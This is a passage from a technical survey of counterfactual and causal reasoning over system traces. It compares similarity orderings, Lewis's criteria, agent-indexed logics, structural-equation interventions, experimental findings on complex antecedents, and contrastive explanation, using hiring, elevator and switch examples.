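On the actual trace, {}^ω, nobody touches anything. Two traces satisfy the antecedent "i at step 0" without unnecessary changes: the error trace, {i}{e}^ω, where the button works, and the wire-cutting trace, {i, g}{}^ω, where it does not.

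| Tracked propositions | Comparison | Changes on the error trace | Changes on the wire-cutting trace | Closest | "There would have been an error" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i, g | subset | i | i, g | error trace | true |
| i, g, e | subset | i, and e at every later step | i, g | both | false |
| i, g, e | counting | infinitely many | 2 | wire-cutting trace | false |
| i, g | counting | 1 | 2 | error trace | true |

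Fine's objection applies in full when we track everything and count the changes, because it is then true that there would have been no error if the button had been pressed. Oddly, the longer the error would last, the less it counts as a consequence of pressing the button. An error lasting only one step would make the two traces tie at two changes each, so there might have been an error, but if the error lasts any longer, the wire-cutting trace is closer.

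If traces are compared only on their inputs, counting and the subset ordering both give the correct result. The objection therefore applies only when the comparison includes the outcome, and it is more serious for counting than for the subset ordering.

### Lewis's ranked criteria

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) agreed that Fine's counterfactual is true, but replied that the similarity relation behind counterfactuals need not match our offhand judgments of how alike two worlds are. He proposed starting from counterfactuals we are sure of and working out which relation would make them true.

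To do this, he compared four kinds of world where Nixon presses the button. He assumed that the actual laws are deterministic, so a world that matches ours up to some moment and then departs from it must contain a "miracle", meaning an event that breaks our world's laws.

| World | What happens | Miracles | Perfect match with the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, and the missiles launch | one small | until shortly before he presses |
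| w₂ | Nixon presses the button without any miracle | none | at no time, since even the remote past differs |
| w₃ | As in w₁, but the signal vanishes on its way to the missiles | two small | until shortly before he presses |
| w₄ | As in w₁, but the signal and every other trace of his act vanish | one small, one very large | at all times except a short interval |

The counterfactual is true if w₁ is the closest. Lewis obtained this result by ranking four considerations in order of importance:

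1. Avoid large and varied violations of law that are spread over many places.
2. Make the region where particular facts match perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity of particular fact.

World w₁ is closer than w₄ by the first criterion and closer than w₂ by the second. Lewis answers Fine's objection by comparing w₁ with w₃. There is no holocaust in w₃, but Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, the wire is slightly warm, and light carrying the image of his finger is on its way into space. The match after he presses is therefore only approximate, which counts for little or nothing, and the second small miracle in w₃ makes it less close than w₁. Lewis was unsure whether approximate similarity should have little weight or none, because different examples supported different answers and he did not know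 why.

However, Lewis's criteria give Fine's verdict when applied directly to the button system. If each changed input counts as a small miracle, the wire-cutting trace has two and the error trace has one. But the wire-cutting trace matches the actual trace perfectly from step 1 onwards, and perfect match outranks avoiding small miracles. A model with three propositions has no side effects, such as fingerprints, to erase, so a second small miracle is enough to restore the perfect match that requires a very large miracle in w₄. Lewis acknowledged that his account depends on the world being complex. He noted that in a world consisting of a single atom, rejoining the actual course of events is no harder than leaving it. Models of computer systems are often simple in the same way.

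Comparing traces only by their inputs keeps part of Lewis's reply, because an unnecessary second change makes a trace less close, just as the second miracle counts against w₃. The ordering gives outputs no weight, so even a perfect match of outputs does not make a trace closer, which goes further than Lewis's fourth criterion. No trace needs a miracle, because every trace follows the system's rules. Those rules leave the inputs open, so pressing the button breaks none of them.

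This works only as long as the antecedent is about inputs. Suppose there had been an error at step 5 of the button system. No trace has an error without an earlier press, so the closest traces are the five with i at one of the steps 0 to 4, and somebody would have pressed the button earlier. Lewis calls such a conditional "back-tracking", and his criteria exclude it. In an example he borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. On the usual reading, if Jim asked Jack for help today, he would somehow have overcome his pride, and Jack would refuse. On the back-tracking reading, there would have been no quarrel, so Jack would help.

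If Jim's pride is one of the system's rules, closest traces can give only the back-tracking reading. An engineer who asks how an error could have arisen wants this reading. The usual reading requires a way to break a rule, which structural equation models provide by letting an intervention override an equation.

### Sets, counts and late divergence

Even with the tracked propositions settled, there are several ways to compare changes. Take the elevator with three floors and track only its actions. On the actual trace, it moves up once and then down forever:

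{b, u}{m, d}({b, d})^ω

The antecedent is "the elevator had reached the top by step 4". One trace that satisfies it, α, changes the downward move at step 1 to an upward one, so the elevator reaches the top at step 2. Another, β, leaves step 1 alone and changes steps 2 and 3, so the elevator reaches the top at step 4. Every other trace that satisfies the antecedent contains all the changes in α or all the changes in β.

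| Ordering | Closest traces | It would have been at the top at step 2 | It would have been at the top at step 4 | It would have been at the bottom at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset | α and β | false | false | true |
| Fewest changed steps | α | true | false | true |
| Latest divergence | β and all traces with the same first four actions | false | true | false |

Counting ranks α closer to the actual trace because α changes one step and β changes two. Late divergence ranks β closer because β agrees with the actual trace for longer. But late divergence ignores everything after the first difference, so β ties with traces on which the elevator stays at the top forever, and we can no longer conclude that the elevator would have come back down.

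Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, give an example in which the choice of distance function decides whether something is a cause. A run with labels a, b, c, d passes through a suspected cause and ends in an unwanted effect. Two other runs avoid the suspected cause, and both branch off at the first step. The first has labels a, b, c, d and avoids the effect, while the second has labels a, b, a, d and reaches it. If we measure how long each alternative visits the same states as the original run, the two tie, so the effect might have occurred anyway and the suspected cause is not a cause. If we count differing labels, only the first alternative is closest, and it avoids the effect, so the suspected cause is a cause.

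Late divergence seems natural because we usually hold the past fixed, but it can favor later and later divergence without limit. Suppose the elevator alternates between up and down forever, and we ask what would have happened if it had ever moved up twice in a row. For any trace on which it does so, there is a closer one on which it does so later. So the elevator would not have reached the top in the first million steps, although nothing prevented it from getting there at step 2. Late divergence also doesn't answer Fine's objection, because the error trace and the wire-cutting trace both depart from the actual one at step 0 and therefore tie.

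Parreaux and colleagues also consider the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose the alternating elevator had moved down at step 0. Under the subset ordering, only that move changes. With Levenshtein distance, we can also insert a downward move at the start, which delays the whole schedule by one step. This counts as a single edit, though it changes the action at every step. We may want this for a timetable. Parreaux and colleagues suggest late divergence when nothing is known about the system's structure, counting when a system passes through fixed layers, and Levenshtein distance when the labels are actions. They leave the question of which distance suits which situation to future experiments.

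In *Counterfactual Reasoning via Grounded Distance*, Aguilera-Ventura, Herzig and colleagues (2023) call counting and the subset relation the only two concrete definitions of distance they know that need no information beyond the atomic propositions. They proved that, given infinitely many atomic propositions, a formula has a model in Lewis's preferred logic of counterfactuals if and only if it has one in which distance is the number of differing propositions. The same formulas are therefore valid under counting as under total orderings in general, so logic alone cannot settle the choice between them.

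This does not show that counting changes is right for a particular system. Counting is symmetric, since it takes as many changes to get from w to v as to get back, but Lewis's orderings need not be. For three worlds w, v and u, he allows v to be closer than u to w, u closer than w to v, and w closer than v to u. No symmetric distances can reproduce this circle, because the distance between w and v would have to be smaller than itself. The proof avoids this problem by copying worlds into a tree and giving the copies new propositions until the counts match the ordering, which a modeller cannot do if the propositions already stand for job fields and genders.

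Logic does separate counting from the subset ordering. Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, point out that one of Lewis's axioms fails when the ordering is not total. The axiom says that if ψ would have held and χ might have held, then ψ would also have held if χ had been added to the antecedent. Round 0 of t provides a counterexample. If the fields had matched, the applicant would still have been a woman. The recruiter might have wanted IT, so it might have been true that the recruiter wanted IT or the applicant was a man. But if we add this disjunction to the antecedent, a trace on which a man applies in sales becomes one of the closest under the subset ordering, so it is no longer true that the applicant would have been a woman. With counting it remains true, because changing only the recruiter's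 field takes fewer changes. Someone who prefers the subset ordering because it does not trade one change against another has to give up this axiom.

### One ordering for each agent

In YLTL, every counterfactual operator has an agent as its index, and a "similarity map" gives each agent its own ordering. For agent a, the map supplies a formula Σ(a)(π, π₁, π₂), which is true if π₁ is at least as close to π as π₂ is. To evaluate it, Finkbeiner and Siber merge the three traces into one and mark each proposition with the trace it came from. The subset ordering then becomes

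Σ(a)(π, π₁, π₂) = G δ ∧ H δ

where δ is the conjunction, over all p in A, of

((p, π) ↮ (p, π₁)) → ((p, π) ↮ (p, π₂))

The arrow ↮ means "differs from", so δ requires every change on π₁ at the current step to also be a change on π₂. G extends this requirement to all later steps and H to all earlier ones. The formula cannot contain counterfactual operators, because their meaning depends on the ordering that the formula defines.

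Late divergence also fits this format. We can require that whenever π₁ differs from π, π₂ differs from π at that step or has done so before. Counting changes does not fit in general, since an LTL formula cannot compare two counts that may both be arbitrarily large.

The same formula determines which traces are accessible. A trace is accessible to agent a if the formula ranks the actual trace as at least as close as that trace. To make a trace inaccessible, the modeller adds a condition that the trace does not satisfy. Finkbeiner and Siber suggest that an applicant may have no use for explanations that involve a different gender, because she cannot act on them. They therefore add to her formula the condition that the applicant's gender is the same on all three traces at every step. The recruiter's formula is still the plain subset ordering.

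Suppose that in round 0 a woman applies in sales and the recruiter wants a man for sales, so she gets no offer. The two orderings give these verdicts:

| Conditional | Recruiter's ordering | Applicant's ordering |
|---|---|---|
| If the applicant had been a man, there might have been an offer | true | false |
| If the applicant had been a man, there would have been an offer | true | true |
| If the applicant had been a man, there would have been no offer | false | true |
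| If the recruiter had wanted a woman, there would have been an offer | true | true |

On the recruiter's ordering, the closest trace with a male applicant changes only the gender, and an offer follows. The applicant has no accessible trace with a man in round 0, so both of her "would" conditionals about being a man are vacuously true, and the "might" conditional is false. Only the "might" conditional distinguishes the two agents in a useful way, which is a good reason to use it in explainability requirements, as Finkbeiner and Siber do. They describe a hiring system that meets such a requirement from the recruiter's point of view but not from the applicant's. Their explanation seems to swap the two agents, since it attributes the true conditionals to the applicant's ordering.

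Making gender inaccessible is very different from leaving it out of A. In the original trace t, the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. If gender is inaccessible, it stays as it was in t, and applying in sales would have brought the applicant an offer. If gender is only left out of A, changing it doesn't make a trace less similar to t. A trace on which a man applies in sales and gets no offer then ties for closest, so it is false that applying in sales would have brought an offer.

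Whether gender should be inaccessible depends on what the applicant wants to do with the answer. Hearing "you would have got an offer as a man" won't help her plan her next application, but it may be the most important thing anyone could tell her if she is considering a discrimination complaint. Her restricted ordering still supports "if the recruiter had wanted a woman, you would have had an offer", which presents the discrimination as a fact about the recruiter instead of a comparison with a male applicant.

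### False beliefs about the system

In YLTL, an agent's similarity relation determines only which traces of the true system are available as alternatives and which of them are closer. Finkbeiner and Siber call this relation "the internal causal model of agent a", which overstates its role. A causal model determines what follows from what, and the system's transition rules do that in the same way for every agent.

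Suppose an applicant wrongly believes that the company ignores gender. In round 0 she applies in IT and afterwards sees that the recruiter wanted a man for sales. She thinks that if she had applied in sales, she would have got an offer. In the true system, a woman who applies in sales when the recruiter wants a man never gets an offer.

On every trace of the system where a woman gets an offer, the recruiter wants a woman. Ranking traces on which the recruiter wants a woman as very close might make the applicant's conditional true, but any ordering that keeps her a woman and makes "I would have had an offer" non-vacuously true also makes "the recruiter would have wanted a woman" true. She does not believe the latter, because she thinks the recruiter's preference would have been the same and would not have mattered.

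The knowledge operator cannot represent her mistake either. An agent knows φ if φ holds on every trace that fits her observations, and the actual trace is always one of these, so whatever she knows is true. YLTL can therefore represent an agent who does not know some facts, or who considers only some alternatives, but it cannot directly represent one who is wrong about how the system works.

This is not a problem if the aim is to give the applicant a correct explanation, but it matters when we want to explain what an agent did. A controller might never press the button i because its designers gave it a model without the wire cutter g, while on the actual trace someone cuts the wire at every step. "If the controller had pressed the button, there would have been an error" is then false, since the wire is still cut on the closest trace. But it is true in the controller's model, which is why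 the controller never pressed the button.

One possible repair is to enlarge the system without changing the logic. We add a second copy of the hiring system in which an offer requires only that the fields match, and label all its states with a new proposition, "imagined". The applicant's ordering then makes only the actual trace and the imagined ones accessible, while the recruiter's ordering excludes the imagined ones. On the closest imagined trace where she applies in sales, the recruiter still wants a man and she gets an offer, which is what she believes.

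One drawback is that every requirement on the system, and every claim about what an agent knows, must now explicitly exclude the imagined traces, or they will count as things that can really happen. Another is that somebody has to write down the agent's mistaken rules. And if she later applies in sales, is rejected, and sees that the recruiter wanted a man for sales, which her rules exclude, she ought to change her mind, but nothing in the logic determines how.

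Another repair would build on the 2025 paper by Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues, in which a state consists of causal rules and facts. One state is at least as close as another to the actual state if it keeps all the actual rules that the other keeps and its changes to the facts are among the other's changes. Lewis's "small miracle" becomes a minimal change to the rules. In their example, a video game has the rule that pressing key 3 makes a character jump. Nobody presses a key, and the character stands still. Under this ordering, it is true that the character might have jumped if the player had pressed key 3, but not that it would have. This is because a state that keeps the rule and has the character jump is incomparable with one that drops the rule and leaves the character standing, much as the error trace was incomparable with the wire-cutting trace when we tracked outputs. To make the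 "would" counterfactual true, one has to add to the antecedent that the rule stays in force.

This semantics lets rules differ from state to state, so it could represent an agent whose rules are not the true ones. But it attaches rules to states rather than agents, requires them to agree with the facts in their state, and does not model time. An account of false beliefs about a running system would have to give each agent its own rules, specify what happens when the facts contradict them, and extend the comparison from single states to whole traces.

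## Closest traces compared with interventions in structural equations

Closest traces always obey the system's rules, so an error at step 5 of the button system meant that someone had pressed the button earlier. An engineer may want to know what would have followed if the error had occurred without a button press. Structural equation models can answer this by suspending the rule that produces the error. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this account of counterfactuals, and he and Joseph Halpern used it to define the causes of particular events.

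### Overriding an equation

The exogenous variables of a structural equation model get their values from outside the model, and a full list of these values is called a context. Every endogenous variable has an equation that computes it from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. We then recompute the variables that depend on it, keeping the context and the other equations fixed.

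Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues use a standard example. Suzy and Billy both decide to throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. The equations are:

- Each child throws if and only if they decide to.
- Suzy hits the bottle if and only if she throws.
- Billy hits it if and only if he throws and Suzy does not hit it.
- The bottle shatters if and only if one of them hits it.

If we intervene so that Suzy does not throw, she still decides to throw, but her decision has no effect. Billy's rock then hits the bottle, which shatters anyway. On the closest traces, by contrast, she would have decided not to throw, because the first rule still applies.

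Closest-trace semantics and interventions agree if the antecedent assigns values to particular inputs, the inputs are free to vary, and the rules determine everything else. In the closest trace, those inputs change, the other inputs stay the same, and the outputs follow from the rules, as they do under an intervention. "If you had applied in sales" is an antecedent of this kind. The two accounts can disagree if the antecedent is about something the system computes.

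### Halpern's definition of actual cause

Suzy's throw seems to have caused the bottle to shatter, although it would have shattered without her. Halpern's modified definition of 2015, which Finkbeiner and Siber restate, gives this result. Some variables X having the values x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

1. The variables in X actually have the values x, and φ is actually true.
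2. There are other values for X, and a set W of other variables, such that φ becomes false if we give X the other values and hold W at its actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets conditions 1 and 2.

To test Suzy's throw, let W contain only the variable "Billy hits the bottle", which is false in the actual case. If we stop Suzy from throwing and hold this variable at false, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle without it, and holding more variables at their actual values cannot change that. Condition 3 rules out "Suzy and Billy both threw" as a cause, because Suzy's throw meets the other conditions by itself.

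### The forest fire as a set of traces

Finkbeiner and Siber show that their 2023 logic can express this definition for acyclic models with true-or-false variables. They give each variable x two switches. The intervention switch i_x sets x to the opposite of its actual value. The contingency switch c_x sets x to its actual value, and takes precedence if both are on.

In their example, someone drops a match, there is no lightning, and a forest burns. Either a match or lightning is enough for a fire.

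| Variable | Actual value | Rule with switches |
|---|---|---|
| lightning (l) | false | l ↔ (i_l ∧ ¬c_l) |
| match (m) | true | m ↔ (¬i_m ∨ c_m) |
| fire (f) | true | f ↔ (((l ∨ m) ∧ ¬i_f) ∨ c_f) |

Propositions can be true only at step 0. All switches are off on the actual trace. The similarity ordering compares traces only by their intervention switches, so traces that differ only in their contingencies are equally close to the actual trace.

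Under Halpern's definition, the causes of the fire are the match and, trivially, the fire itself. In the trace logic, this becomes the claim that f and m are both true and that "if the fire or the match had been absent, there might have been no fire" holds with a weakest antecedent. This "might" must be Lewis's original one, which requires that for every trace satisfying the antecedent, some trace at least as close satisfies the antecedent and has no fire.

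The fire or the match can be absent only if i_f or i_m is on. If one of these switches is on and everything else is off, there is no fire. Every trace that satisfies the antecedent is therefore at least as far from the actual trace as some trace without a fire, so the conditional is true.

The antecedent is the weakest, because adding "or lightning had struck" makes the conditional false. The addition admits the trace where only i_l is on, and the forest burns on that trace and on every trace at least as close. Under Existential Might, the conditional would stay true, since it needs only one closest trace without a fire, and the absence of lightning would then wrongly count as a cause.

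The theorem requires that antecedents not mention the switches, a restriction that Finkbeiner and Siber do not state. Otherwise we could weaken the antecedent by adding the trace where i_m and c_m are both on. The match falls and the forest burns on that trace, but it ties with a trace without a fire, so the conditional would stay true.

If lightning had struck as well, neither the match nor the lightning would be a cause by itself, because the other would still start the fire. Together they would be a cause, and the weakest antecedent would be "there is no fire, or there is neither lightning nor a match". In general, the antecedent has one alternative for each cause.

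The encoding works because the modeller has built in a way to break each rule. The rules with switches also depend on the actual values, so each new context needs a new set of traces. Finkbeiner and Siber reply that interventions rewrite equations too.

### Actual causes without interventions

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues do without switches. Using their ordering from the video game example, which compares states by both their rules and their facts, they proved that, in acyclic models, a combination of facts is an actual cause of an effect in Halpern's sense if and only if these three statements are true:

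1. The facts hold. (The effect must also have occurred, which their third statement guarantees.)
2. If all of these facts had been otherwise and the exogenous variables had kept their values, the effect might not have occurred.
3. For any smaller selection of the variables involved, whatever values they had taken, the effect would still have occurred if the exogenous variables had kept theirs.

The definition now uses "might" instead of the set W. Suppose Suzy had not thrown, although both children had decided to. One closest state breaks only the rule that links her throw to her decision, so Billy hits the bottle and it shatters. Another also breaks the rule for Billy's hit, so he still does not hit the bottle and it survives. The first state keeps more rules, but the second preserves the fact that Billy did not hit the bottle. Neither is closer, so the bottle might have survived.

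The same incomparability was a nuisance in the video game example, but here it does what Halpern's contingencies do.

A broader question is whether conditionals about interventions obey Lewis's logic. According to Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues, David Galles and Pearl used interventions to order worlds by similarity, counting a world as closer if fewer local interventions separate it from the actual one. Galles and Pearl claimed that acyclic structural equations place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those of Lewis's logic.

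Halpern (2013), in *From Causal Models to Counterfactual Structures*, found that acyclic models correspond exactly to a subclass of Lewis's models. The correspondence fails for cyclic models whose equations always have a unique solution, even though Galles and Pearl's earlier argument relating the two frameworks should also cover them. Galles and Pearl had considered one of Lewis's axioms irrelevant because it contains an "or", which their language lacked, but Halpern showed that the axiom matters.

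Interventions alone do not settle how to evaluate an antecedent containing "or", since "set A or B to false" does not specify which to set. *Interventionist Counterfactuals* (Briggs, 2012) extended the account to such antecedents. In the resulting logic, modus ponens fails for some conditionals, and replacing an antecedent with a logically equivalent one can change a conditional's truth value. Such a replacement never changes the truth value under Lewis's semantics or closest-trace semantics.

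### Interventions at a time step

*Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) adds time to structural equations. The model starts from default values, and each equation computes a variable's next value from the values one step earlier. An intervention sets a variable to a value at a given step. The formula that follows the intervention can use temporal operators, including those for the past.

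In one example, a patient recovers after treatment at two consecutive steps and then stays well. The recovery variable starts at 0, rises to ½ after one treatment, and reaches 1 after two in a row. If the patient is not treated at the step after the first treatment, the variable falls back to 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
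| Recovery | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Recovery with an extra treatment at step 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So if the patient had also received treatment at step 1, they would have been well from step 3 onwards. (Gladyshev and colleagues put the extra treatment at step 0, but by their own equations that would have made no difference.)

Recovery depends on its own earlier value here. In an ordinary structural equation model, this dependence would be a cycle, and equations with cycles can have several solutions or none. Including time in the model avoids this problem because each influence takes effect one step later.

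An intervention can also make the patient well at step 4 without any extra treatment, and we can then ask what follows. An ordering on the traces of the unmodified system cannot do this. The closest traces in which the patient is well at step 4 have an extra treatment at step 1 or step 3. To get the interventional reading, the modeller has to add an override to the system. In the button system, this could be an input o that starts an error at the next step. The counterfactual "If o had been on at step 4, there would have been an error at step 5 and nobody would have pressed the button" is then true, but its antecedent has to mention o.

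The antecedents of Gladyshev and colleagues are finite lists of values at particular steps, so they cannot express "if the patient had ever had three treatments in a row" or "if the treatments had eventually stopped for good". Closest traces can handle both, because any temporal formula can be the antecedent and the ordering determines the changes it requires. With an intervention, the person asking has to specify the changes. However, each intervention produces exactly one sequence of values, so "would" and "might" never differ. Checking takes time polynomial in the size of a full table of the equations, but the table grows exponentially with the number of variables.

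### Two switches and a light

Under closest-trace semantics, "A or B is down" and "A and B are not both up" are equivalent antecedents if every switch is either up or down. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, tested whether English speakers treat them alike. Participants read about a hallway with switches A and B at opposite ends and saw a wiring diagram. The light is on whenever the switches are in the same position. Both are currently up, so the light is on.

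Each participant judged one of five conditionals as true, false or indeterminate. They also judged a control sentence, which said that the light would be off if both switches were down. Ciardelli and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who did not judge the control sentence false. This left 1,425 of the 2,299 participants, all native speakers of American English.

| Conditional | Participants | True | False | Indeterminate |
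|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A was down, off | 256 | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| If B was down, off | 235 | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| If A or B was down, off | 362 | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| If A and B were not both up, off | 372 | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| If A and B were not both up, on | 200 | 22% | 32% | 47% |

No similarity ordering can make the first two conditionals true and the fourth false. Any closest world where the switches are not both up is either a closest world where A is down or a closest world where B is down, and if the first two conditionals are true, the light is off in all of those worlds. The same inference is valid for Universal Would, so the result still holds when traces can be incomparable.

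A similar case arises in the hiring system. In round 1 of the trace t, the applicant and the recruiter both chose sales, and she got an offer. Under the subset ordering, she would have had no offer if they had not both chosen sales. Moving both to IT includes every change needed to move only the applicant, so the trace where both choose IT is not among the closest. If people read this counterfactual as they read the one about the switches, many will reject it, because a match in IT would also have brought an offer. The formula is true by definition, but it would be safer to tell the applicant separately what would have happened if she alone had changed fields and if the recruiter alone had.

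Ciardelli and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. When both switches were down, 81% of people agreed that "A or B is down" and 91% agreed that "A and B are not both up", so people take the two phrases to be true in the same situations. When the researchers changed the wiring so that the light was on only if both switches were up, 85% accepted the "not both up" conditional with "off". Its wording is therefore not too hard to follow. But each person judged only one of the five conditionals, so the experiment does not show how many people would accept the first two and reject the fourth.

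Ciardelli and colleagues propose replacing minimal change with an account in which a supposition puts some facts at stake, and these can vary freely while the background stays fixed. "A is down" leaves B in the background, but "A and B are not both up" puts both switches at stake, so both could be down. An "or", by contrast, introduces two suppositions, which we consider one at a time.

### Is negation to blame?

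*The similarity approach strikes back*, by Schulz, argues that this proposal is still based on an ordering. The proposal keeps only the facts that still hold under every minimal way of making the antecedent true, which amounts to considering all antecedent worlds up to a certain distance instead of only the closest.

She also tested a case that the proposal gets wrong. The wiring is the same, but the power is out, switch A is down and switch B is up. Participants judged the conditional that if the power was working and A and B were not both up, the light would still be off. The antecedent is compatible with the switches' actual positions, so both theories keep them fixed and make the conditional true. Of 51 participants, 27 judged it false and 14 true.

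Schulz therefore attributes the problem to negation. In her account, "not both up" introduces three alternatives, in which only A is down, only B is down, or both are down. We evaluate each alternative separately, using similarity as before. The light is on when both are down, so the conditional is false.

Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, tested the role of negation with a simpler scenario, in which twins Arthur and Bill try to balance a see-saw. Each experiment had about 200 participants. They found the same difference between "or" and "not both". But people also accepted counterfactuals with "if Arthur or Bill were not on the left" less often than those with "if Arthur or Bill were on the right", although the two clauses describe the same situations.

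Negation affected participants' choices even when the antecedent was about one twin. Participants chose pictures of what things would look like if the antecedent were true. After an antecedent such as "if Arthur was on the right", 11% included the picture with both twins on the right in their choice. After "if Arthur was not on the left", about half did, and after "not both on the left", about three quarters did. Romoli and colleagues conclude that negation introduces alternatives, which depend partly on the question under discussion, and that the minimal-change requirement can be kept. Ciardelli and colleagues had found no such effect when they replaced "down" with "not up", but they had to discard 72% of the answers in that test.

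Interventions face these difficulties too. In *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter argues that the proposal of Ciardelli and colleagues, which he treats as a theory of interventions, makes several wrong predictions about complex antecedents. He argues that these errors point to a general problem for such theories.

The results of a later experiment are harder to explain by negation. McHugh and Klochowicz (2024), in *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, tested a rule called Reciprocity. Under this rule, when B would hold if A did and A would hold if B did, anything that would hold if A did would also hold if B did. The rule is valid for closest traces because the closest A-traces and the closest B-traces are the same when both premises hold. McHugh and Klochowicz prove the rule valid for Lewis's 1981 truth condition,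 which is Universal Would.

In one of the three scenarios, a light is on if switch A is in the middle and switch B is in the middle or up. A is in the middle, B is down, and part of the diagram is shaded. Participants judged what would happen if B, or both switches, were in the shaded area. There are three premises: if B were in the area, both switches would be; if both were, B would be; and if B were, the light would be on. The conclusion is that if both were in the area, the light would be on.

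The analysis included 78 of the 80 participants. Half of these 78 accepted all the premises but rejected the conclusion in at least one scenario. When participants accepted all the premises, they rejected the conclusion 28% of the time. The switch sentences contain neither "not" nor "or", so alternatives introduced by those words cannot explain the result.

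## Explaining why one outcome occurred rather than another

The conditionals in the earlier sections started from a given antecedent. An applicant who asks why she got no offer starts from the outcome and wants to know what would have changed it. There are often several answers, and the outcome she expected instead helps to select among them.

In "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, which happened, and Q is the foil, which did not. People often leave out the foil and expect the listener to guess it. *Contrastive explanation* (Tim Miller, 2021) retells the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's example of how the listener can guess wrong. A journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks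 rather than not robbing at all.

### The difference that matters

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton describes a famine in India. A local farmer blames the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not stocking enough food. Both are right about the causes, but they are comparing the famine with different alternatives, or foils. The drought explains why there was a famine that year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why there was one in India rather than in other countries.

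Miller argues that the foil matters because someone can explain why P occurred rather than Q without being able to explain P fully. The philosopher Dennis Temple had argued instead that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?". Miller's example is a program that classifies pictures of arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stinger. Someone who knows only that the animal in a picture has four wings cannot fully explain why the program answered "bee", because the answer also depends on the other features. But they can explain why it answered "bee" rather than "fly", since a fly has two wings.

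Lipton's own condition, which Miller takes from a 1990 article, is that we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. For example, Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, because Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not. Lewis had instead proposed citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. His example was that he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that on this account Monash's invitation would explain the choice even if Oxford had also invited him.

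### Foils on closest traces

To translate "why P rather than Q?" into the logic, we look for an antecedent α that meets three conditions at position i of the actual trace:

1. P is true and Q is false.
2. α □→ Q is true.
3. α ◇→ Q is true.

The third condition rules out impossible antecedents, for which every "would" statement is vacuously true. If some accessible trace satisfies α, the third condition follows from the second. We need not add that α is false on the actual trace, because if it were true there, the actual trace would be among the closest α-traces and Q would have to hold on it.

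The explainability requirements of Finkbeiner and Siber use only "might", so some vague answers satisfy them. In round 0 of the trace t, a woman applied in IT while the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. The two closest alternatives to IT are sales, which would have got her an offer, and accounting, which would not. "If you had not applied in IT, you might have had an offer" is therefore true. The corresponding "would" conditional is false, so the second condition excludes this answer.

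When more than two outcomes are possible, a different foil can lead to a completely different explanation. In the earlier elevator example, the elevator moves up at step 0 and down at step 1. Someone might ask why it is at the bottom at step 2.

| Foil: where it might have been at step 2 | What would have put it there |
|---|---|
| At the top | Moving up at step 1 |
| In the middle | Moving down at step 0 and up at step 1 |
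| Anywhere but the bottom | Moving up at step 1, which takes it to the top |

Moving down from the bottom floor leaves the elevator where it is. The answer for the middle floor changes both moves, because changing only step 1 to a move up would take the elevator past the middle floor. In the last row, the foil is the plain negation of the fact. Its closest trace leads to the top floor, so a person who had expected the middle floor would get an answer about the top floor instead.

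Lipton gives a more practical example, in which a car belches black smoke and its owner wants to know why. Many causes of the smoke also make the car run normally, so removing one of them might stop the smoke only by stopping the engine. The owner's foil is therefore "the car runs normally" rather than "there is no smoke".

In the hiring system, the foil can determine who would have had to act differently. If the applicant asks why she got no offer rather than an offer in sales, the answer is that she did not apply in sales. If she asks why she got no offer rather than an offer in IT, the answer is that the recruiter did not want anyone for IT.

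According to Lipton, when we ask for an explanation, we often want to know how the past would have differed if the outcome had been different. Such backward conditionals tend to be vague, because there are many ways for something not to happen. Lipton thinks much of the point of naming a foil is to make them more specific. Lewis's standard reading of counterfactuals keeps the past the same, except for a small miracle shortly before the event. Lipton replies that, under this reading, the laws of nature would have been different if you had not seen his article, which he finds incredible.

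Closest traces fit Lipton's view because they never break the system's rules. We can therefore also search backwards, by taking the foil as the antecedent and listing the closest traces where it holds. In round 0 of t, there are three closest traces with an offer: the applicant moves to sales, the recruiter moves to IT, or both move to accounting. Each gives an antecedent that meets the three conditions.

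### Testing every part of an explanation

"If you had applied in sales and been a woman" fails Finkbeiner and Siber's test for unnecessary parts in round 0 of t, because applying in sales would have been enough. Whether an applicant needs to change one attribute or two depends on the recruiter. Here are the results for a woman who applied in IT:

| If she had … | Recruiter wants a woman for sales | Recruiter wants a man for sales |
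|---|---|---|
| applied in sales | offer | no offer |
| been a man | no offer | no offer |
| applied in sales and been a man | no offer | offer |

When the recruiter wants a man for sales, neither change is enough by itself, so the combination passes.

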